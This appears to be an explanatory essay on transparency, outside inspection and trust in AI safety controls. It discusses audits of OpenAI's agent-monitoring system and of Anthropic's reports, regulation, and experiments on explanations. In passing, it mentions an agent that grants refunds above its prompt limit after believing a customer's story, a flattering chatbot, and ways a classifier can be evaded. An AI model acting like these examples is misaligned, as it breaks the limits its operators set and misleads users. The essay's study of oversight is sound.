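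Random checks need a different tool, because a customer who is picked may suspect that an employee just dislikes them. Suppose the shop wants staff to review one claim in 20 at random. It picks a secret number from 0 to 19 and publishes a hash that commits it to that number. The customer then sends a number from the same range, the shop reveals its own, and staff review the claim if the two add up to 0 or 20. If the shop picked 7, for example, staff review the claim only if the customer sent 13. The shop has to choose first, so it can't steer the result if the customer's choice is unpredictable, and neither can the customer, who chooses without seeing the shop's number. Kroll and colleagues use tools of this kind to redesign the US diversity visa lottery, which selects would-be immigrants at random.

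They also acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule a good one. A shop that limited every customer to one claim in ten years would still be procedurally regular. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools can't guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code, and that people should keep auditing the results.

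The method can prove some claims about a rule's content, such as that a lender's system ignores race, but only if someone can state the claim exactly. The shop could in principle prove that a secret Cedar policy never permits a refund above $500, but not that its classifier catches fraud. Kroll and colleagues also say that makers have to design for accountability from the start, so the method helps little with the closed controls that companies already use.

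### Reliability as grounds for trust

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They relied on it because it worked, and some philosophers think people can rely on closed software for the same reason. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend this view for medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), calling it *computational reliabilism*. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody can follow the steps. Evidence of reliability can come from the software's record in earlier use, expert judgement, checks against known results, and tests of whether its results hold up when conditions change.

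None of this requires the maker to publish anything, but somebody has to measure the reliability, and for AI safety controls that is usually the maker. The maker also has to find out which decisions were wrong. In the shop's example week, the classifier held 40 of 50 frauds. Staff can confirm those 40, but the shop learns of a missed fraud only if later evidence reveals it. If it discovers two of the ten missed frauds, it will calculate that the classifier caught 40 of 42, or 95%, when the true figure is 80%. Hospitals have this problem too, but they can often find the tumours that a scan missed by following up patients.

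Last year's record is also a fair guide to how well software will detect tumours this year, but it is a less reliable guide for fraud, because fraudsters change their methods in response to the software. If somebody posts a dependable way to evade the classifier and half of all fraudsters use it, the classifier will catch 40% of frauds instead of 80%, however accurate its record was until then.

A reliabilist can rightly reply that a control's record should also include attacks by skilled testers, so Anthropic's bounty programmes are better evidence than a score on ordinary messages. But most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had excellent test results beforehand, and even a good record becomes weaker evidence as better attackers appear.

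Durán and Jongsma think that even in medicine, a reliable result is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting on it.

### Inspection under confidentiality

An outsider can also measure a control's reliability without publishing the control. Security researchers often do this through bug bounties and *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public after a delay. According to Hall and colleagues, even in ordinary software some bounty programmes have terms that prohibit the research they are supposed to reward. In AI, developers have targeted researchers over their work and told some to redact parts of their findings.

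Because of these restrictions, if nobody has published a flaw in a closed classifier, outsiders can't tell whether nobody found one or the finder had to keep quiet. Hall and colleagues want AI companies to adopt a clear, written disclosure process, and note that in security a government body sometimes acts as a go-between.

Some software companies hire outside auditors and commit in advance to publishing the report. The commitment matters because without it, companies can withhold bad results. Suppose ten companies have their controls audited and four of the audits go badly. If the companies publish all six good reports but only one of the bad ones, 86% of the published audits will be favourable, compared with 60% of all the audits.

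AI companies have so far kept more control than that. In July and August 2026, two non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the closed system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

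The review probably made OpenAI's monitoring more trustworthy, since it found flaws that OpenAI's own staff had missed or left in place. But it gave outsiders much weaker grounds for trusting the system, because they know it had flaws in July and have only OpenAI's account of its condition since then.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators that Anthropic announced in October. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier, and METR is the only evaluator in the third.

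| Arrangement | What inspectors can see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilot | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Anthropic, first tier | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Findings without approval; they may publicly challenge redactions |
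| Anthropic, third tier | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Much the same as in the second tier |

Even the third tier excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. The last exclusion could make learned safeguards harder to assess. For example, one stage of Anthropic's production classifier reads Claude's internal activity, and an inspector who can't see how Claude is built may have trouble judging how that stage could fail.

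### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best illustration of how such terms work in practice is a separate METR project on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project began before the tiers existed and did not concern safeguards. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's data. They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys and measures of computing power, and held about 15 interviews, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

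METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

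Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right call. The reason is plausible, but the redactions are a serious loss to readers in this case, because METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Careful people could disagree about what such evidence means, so readers have more to gain from seeing it than if it had pointed clearly one way.

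METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. The public version described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was therefore literally defensible, but METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe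 from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is a strong argument for private inspection. Even outsiders who read the public report carefully couldn't have known that the private one expressed less certainty. An inspector with similar access to a closed classifier could catch a company that advertised an error rate its own records didn't support.

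The redaction statement also helps readers decide how far to rely on each report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can reasonably give that report more weight than the November one, at least as far as missing evidence is concerned.

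### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. It must describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, judge whether those safeguards are adequate and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. They don't have to publish a classifier's rules, threshold or error rates.

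SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer then has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office gets signatories' safety frameworks and Model Reports without redactions. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning society-wide dangers. A summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards in general terms. Companies may leave out anything that would make the safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information.

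The Californian rule is better for showing readers what is missing, and the European one is better for getting the full text to an inspector. Neither guarantees that someone who has seen the full text will tell the public whether the redactions were fair, as METR can do at Anthropic. A law could combine all three safeguards. Neither set of rules imposes any requirements on the refund shop, which only uses other companies' models.

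### An inspector with a secret standard

The US government tests AI models without telling the public what they have to pass. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a testing programme, described as voluntary, for the most advanced models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary written later that month by a former White House staffer, argues that it works in practice as a licensing system. The author points to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and to the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government had requested. (The piece carries a disclaimer that its views are not OpenAI's.)

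The author complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval. It was also unclear whether the government would publish a standard once it had one, because the order relies on classified testing. The commentary dates from the first weeks of the programme, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

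Fable 5 returned in July, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. Outsiders can't tell whether officials held that classifier to a demanding standard, a lax one or none at all, so the model's return gives customers very little reason to rely on the classifier.

Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because developers can game published tests, and test questions about weapons might themselves be dangerous. But the government could still publish which dangers it tests for, how well a safeguard has to perform and who does the testing, just as exam boards publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret until the exam.

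### Whether trust has only moved to the inspector

A customer who relies on METR's word about a closed control can't check METR's reasoning either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself.

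Moving trust from the company to an inspector can still be worthwhile if the inspector has less reason to mislead people. Anthropic could lose customers if its classifiers looked weak, and METR would not. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens to use them. METR has also criticised Anthropic in public more than once. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. This is good evidence that METR isn't just flattering Anthropic, but a critical review harms Anthropic much less than a delayed launch would, and nobody has seen what happens when an inspection could delay a launch.

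UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank supervisors have legal powers and banks can't choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators. Anthropic has given up its right to veto METR's findings, which partly answers this objection, but it can still end the arrangement.

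When inspectors publish their methods, readers can judge what an inspection could have caught, even if they can't see the evidence. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that redactions and limits on access be disclosed. Readers also need to know what an inspector didn't examine. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and that METR didn't review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. After an earlier review of Anthropic in 2025, METR said its own practices at the time would not work against a developer who tried to game them.

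Using several inspectors is the most promising way to make private inspection trustworthy, but only if they don't all depend on the same company for what they see. METR and Redwood both examined OpenAI's monitoring system, but in the same exercise and under the same terms. If OpenAI had withheld an important document, both would probably have missed it. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, which should at least increase the number of inspectors. An inspector with legal powers would help more. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, which would let people whom Anthropic didn't choose judge both the evidence and the redactions.

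## Whether visible controls gain more trust, and whether they deserve it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks more trust is the wrong aim, though a shop that publishes its refund rule probably hopes to gain it from customers. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she points to the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and would have done better to trust less. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy.

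O'Neill also says, in a lecture on a University of Cambridge website, that people don't need trust where they have proof. A customer who has seen a solver's proof that the shop's Cedar rule never permits more than $100 doesn't have to trust the rule on that point, but still has to trust the shop to run the rule and give it true information.

The shop's own controls could end up in any of four positions:

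| | People trust it | People distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | The $100 limit in Cedar, if every refund goes through it | The random check of one claim in 20, which some customers mistake for an employee's dislike of them |
| **Unreliable** | The sentence in the system prompt that tells the agent not to refund more than $100 | The ownership check that takes the owner's name from the agent, which an engineer backs up with a staff review |

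The shop owner loses money by relying on the prompt, because the agent sometimes believes a story about a supervisor. A customer who resents the random check loses less, but may leave for a shop with worse controls.

A rise in average trust doesn't mean people make fewer mistakes about whom to trust. Suppose 50 of 100 shops have reliable controls, and customers trust half of the reliable shops and half of the unreliable ones. They are right about the 25 reliable shops they trust and the 25 unreliable shops they distrust, or 50 in all. If every shop then publishes its controls and customers trust 70% of each kind, they are right about 35 reliable shops and 15 unreliable ones, which is still 50. Publication reduces mistakes only if trust rises more for the reliable shops than for the unreliable ones. To detect that, an experiment has to include both reliable and unreliable systems, but many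 experiments on transparency measure only how much people trust.

### Access and explanation

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust an AI safety control more when they can inspect it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied guardrails, but it varied how chatbots refused risky requests, not whether participants could see the rules behind the refusals. Each participant had four conversations with the chatbots, then rated how satisfied and frustrated they were and whether they would use the chatbot again.

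The closest experiments concern algorithms that governments use. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, asked people about a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and compared the effects of making the algorithm accessible and explaining its decision. Explanation did more for trust, and the effects differed between the two cases. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the study in China. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, records the outcome as mixed, because explanations again raised trust but access mattered too. Li and Sun (2025), in *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?*, found in two survey experiments that accountability had more influence than access.

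Access may therefore raise trust a little, but less than telling people why they got the decision they did. Someone who is allowed to examine an algorithm still has to do the work or find an expert to do it, while an explanation is useful immediately.

Across the wider literature, most of which predates chatbots, the link between explanations and trust is weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, which means explainability statistically accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). The correlation also doesn't show which came first, since people who already trust a system may find it easier to understand.

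An average can also hide large effects on the people who care most about a decision. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh and lenient graders. One group read only that their peers had given them this grade. A second group also read how the algorithm corrected for bias, and a third group read all of this and also saw the original grades and the adjustments. Kizilcec then measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

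| What learners saw | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the procedure and the original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Transparency made no significant difference to trust overall. Among disappointed learners, the description of the procedure restored trust, but the extra data removed it again. Kizilcec suggests that the raw grades confused people or drew their attention back to the bad result. Each cell had about 17 people, so the exact numbers are imprecise. They also don't measure whether the trust was well placed, because nobody checked the grades against a correct answer. Trust was highest among satisfied learners who had read only that their peers had given them the grade, with no mention of the algorithm.

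The disappointed learners are much like the customer who asks for $240 and gets nothing. If the pattern holds, the shop would gain more trust by telling that customer "we refund up to $100 automatically, and staff handle larger claims" than by linking to all its Cedar code. Customers who get their refunds probably won't read the explanation or the code.

### Explanations that explain nothing

A shop with a bad rule can also write an explanation for it, so it matters whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence. Researchers test this with *placebic* explanations, which look like explanations but contain no new information.

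Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans at what age various imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. During ten practice problems, a third of the participants got no explanation of the right answers. Another third got useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger payments. The rest got empty explanations, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual".

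In the test that followed, people who had read the useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years per answer, compared with 3.05 for those who had read the empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. The empty explanations hadn't helped, yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. A company that surveyed its customers' satisfaction would not have found out that one set of explanations was useless.

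Satisfaction isn't the same as trust, and earlier experiments disagree about whether empty explanations raise trust. Shymanski and colleagues cite one by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised trust in a food recommendation system as much as real ones did. In another, by Liu, empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. In a third, people who saw meaningless explanations of an image classifier had significantly different confidence in it from people who saw meaningful ones. A company therefore can't count on an empty explanation to raise trust.

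Real explanations can raise trust whatever form they take. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, ran two experiments, the second with 1,005 people, and found that explanations of any kind raised trust. They suggest that citizens may respond to seeing the government try to explain, whatever the explanation contains. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that 213 participants likewise trusted a system more once it provided explanations, whether in pictures, rules or ordinary sentences.

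Explanations can also reduce warranted trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people who received full explanations trusted a trustworthy system less than people who received none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complicated. Short explanations of why the system had chosen one action over another did better.

Expertise seems to help people judge how much to trust an AI system. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) had participants decide on loans with the help of two AI systems, one better than the other. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices responded most to whether there was an explanation, while experts adjusted their trust according to which system they were using. The study is preliminary, but if the result is right, publishing a control informs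 experts more than the general public.

### Seeing the rule and missing the mistake

The strongest argument for showing people a control is that they will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Everyone saw the same flats and predicted prices, but only some could see the formula.

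People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict. They were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary flats, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula had the reason for the mistake on their screens, but they corrected it less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

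Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula was distracting people from the flat. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the difference between the two groups practically disappeared. People also did better in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the formula. The problem therefore seems to be inattention, which designers can address.

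*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found something similar with a rule much more like a safety control. The study showed 8,860 British adults five decisions on credit applications and paid them for correctly judging which to challenge. Every participant got some explanation. One group saw only a description of the data available to the algorithm, while another also saw which facts mattered and the exact rule that decided whether someone could borrow.

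The description of the data worked best on average. It helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored a relevant fact, but made them worse at noticing when a fact was wrong. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but were worse at judging them.

Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People given more information may have more to search through, or people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is good. The second would be a serious problem for published policy code. A customer who reads the shop's rule can easily confirm that $99 is less than $100, but may never notice that the rule lets someone claim $99 fifty times.

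These participants were members of the public working quickly on unfamiliar tasks. An auditor with a solver and a week to work would presumably do better. The results are a good reason not to treat ordinary customers as inspectors, but they don't show that inspection is useless.

### How people who never read the rule can benefit

Customers can benefit from a shop's published refund rule without reading it, because the shop knows that someone might read it. Suppose a shop could save $20,000 a year by refusing every customer's first refund request, since many people won't ask again. If customers found out about this rule, the shop would lose $500,000 in sales. The rule is worth the risk only if the chance of exposure is below 4% a year (20,000 / 500,000).

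If the shop has 10,000 customers, and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of reading the rule, spotting the trick and telling others, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. So the shop will leave the trick out, and even customers who have never heard of Cedar will get their refunds.

The risk of exposure deters only tricks that the shop knows about and readers can recognise. If the shop trained its classifier to hold more messages from poorer districts, exposure would be less likely, because someone would have to test the classifier instead of just reading a rule.

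Customers can also benefit from experts' judgement through the public trust mechanisms that Hall and colleagues describe. Besides certification and testing, these include professional standards and the ethics boards that review research on human subjects. In computing, much of this benefit comes through shared components. Companies that keep their own designs secret still use encryption methods that outside experts have publicly tried to break, so a customer who types a card number into a website benefits from that scrutiny without knowing it.

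Hall and colleagues think such mechanisms are most necessary where people can't avoid a technology and can't see the harm it does. An employee doesn't choose the employer's payroll system, and someone whose data leaks may never find out. These people put little pressure on companies to be open, and companies have little reason to be open without it. Hall and colleagues suggest that legal intervention may be necessary.

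Opening a control to inspection helps only if someone inspects it, the findings reach other people, and the maker fixes the flaws. The probabilities of these steps multiply. If outsiders have a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, an 80% chance of being free to report it, and a 50% chance of getting the maker to act, the maker will fix only 20% of flaws (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). The Planning Inspectorate's login credential sat on GitHub for 18 months because nobody inspected it. Outsiders did inspect OpenAI's monitoring system, but the public got only a summary. Even where reviewers raise security concerns openly, as in OpenSSL and PHP, developers try to fix fewer than half of them.

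Publishing a finding is useful even if the maker does nothing, because people who know about the flaw can, in O'Neill's terms, place their distrust well. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* similarly argues that audits deserve to be connected with trust only if they can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness. If every product gets a certificate, customers can't use it to tell which products to trust.

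People also have to trust the experts who give the verdict. When *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) asked interviewees who should issue labels for AI systems, the most popular choice was an unbiased third party, though people also liked the idea of open-source access to the labelling method. In focus groups on labels for AI-generated images, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that participants had little trust in automatic detection and worried that AI developers might interfere. Their trust was also fragile once labels turned out to be wrong. A certificate for the shop's classifier could lose trust in the same way, because even a good classifier makes mistakes that customers will notice.

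### Openness as an advertisement

A public rule protects customers only while someone is likely to inspect it. If each of the shop's 10,000 customers assumes that somebody else has checked the rule, each customer's chance of finding the trick might fall to one in a million. The chance of exposure is then about 1% a year, below the 4% that deters the shop, so the shop can profit from the trick even though the rule is still public.

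Some evidence suggests that people mistake the appearance of openness for actual openness. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Links to sources raised participants' trust in the answers, and did so just as much when the links were broken or invented. Li and Aral call this a "veneer of rigor". The effect was stronger among people with less education.

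The experiment is less clear about whether openness discourages checking. Participants who trusted the answers more spent less time evaluating them, but participants who were given links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who weren't. The links therefore don't seem to have made people lazy, but they raised trust without helping people tell good sources from bad ones.

A link to a code repository could easily have the same effect, although nobody seems to have tested this. The shop could truthfully advertise that "our safety engine is open source", because Cedar is. A customer might conclude that the refund rules are public or that experts have approved them, but neither necessarily follows. Hall and colleagues mention the term *openwashing* for developers who call their products open source without following open-source principles. Because of the same problem, Jin and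 colleagues warn developers not to present proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

Publication can still be a good sign if makers of bad controls have reason to avoid it. A shop whose Cedar policy refuses every first request won't want to publish it, because one reader could embarrass the shop by posting a few lines. If most honest shops publish, customers have some reason to be suspicious of one that doesn't. A shop with a poor classifier risks much less by publishing the weights, because the fault is much harder to find. Openness is therefore better evidence of good policy code than of a good learned safeguard, and a vague claim to be "open" is weak evidence of either.

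An honest company might try to prevent false confidence by publishing its control's weaknesses too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested something similar with a chatbot that flattered its users. A banner warning about the flattery, shown throughout the conversation, lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw the warning trusted its morals less than about 57% of those who saw none. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by even less, and the chatbot's advice influenced people almost as much as it did without the warning. A banner saying only that they were talking to an AI made no significant difference.

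If the shop announced that its classifier misses one fraud in five, its staff might likewise accept the figure but still approve whatever the classifier let through. The note about the unusual flat was far more effective, probably because it showed people which prediction to doubt. The shop could similarly mark individual messages that look unlike anything in the classifier's tests, so that staff know when to read the claim themselves.
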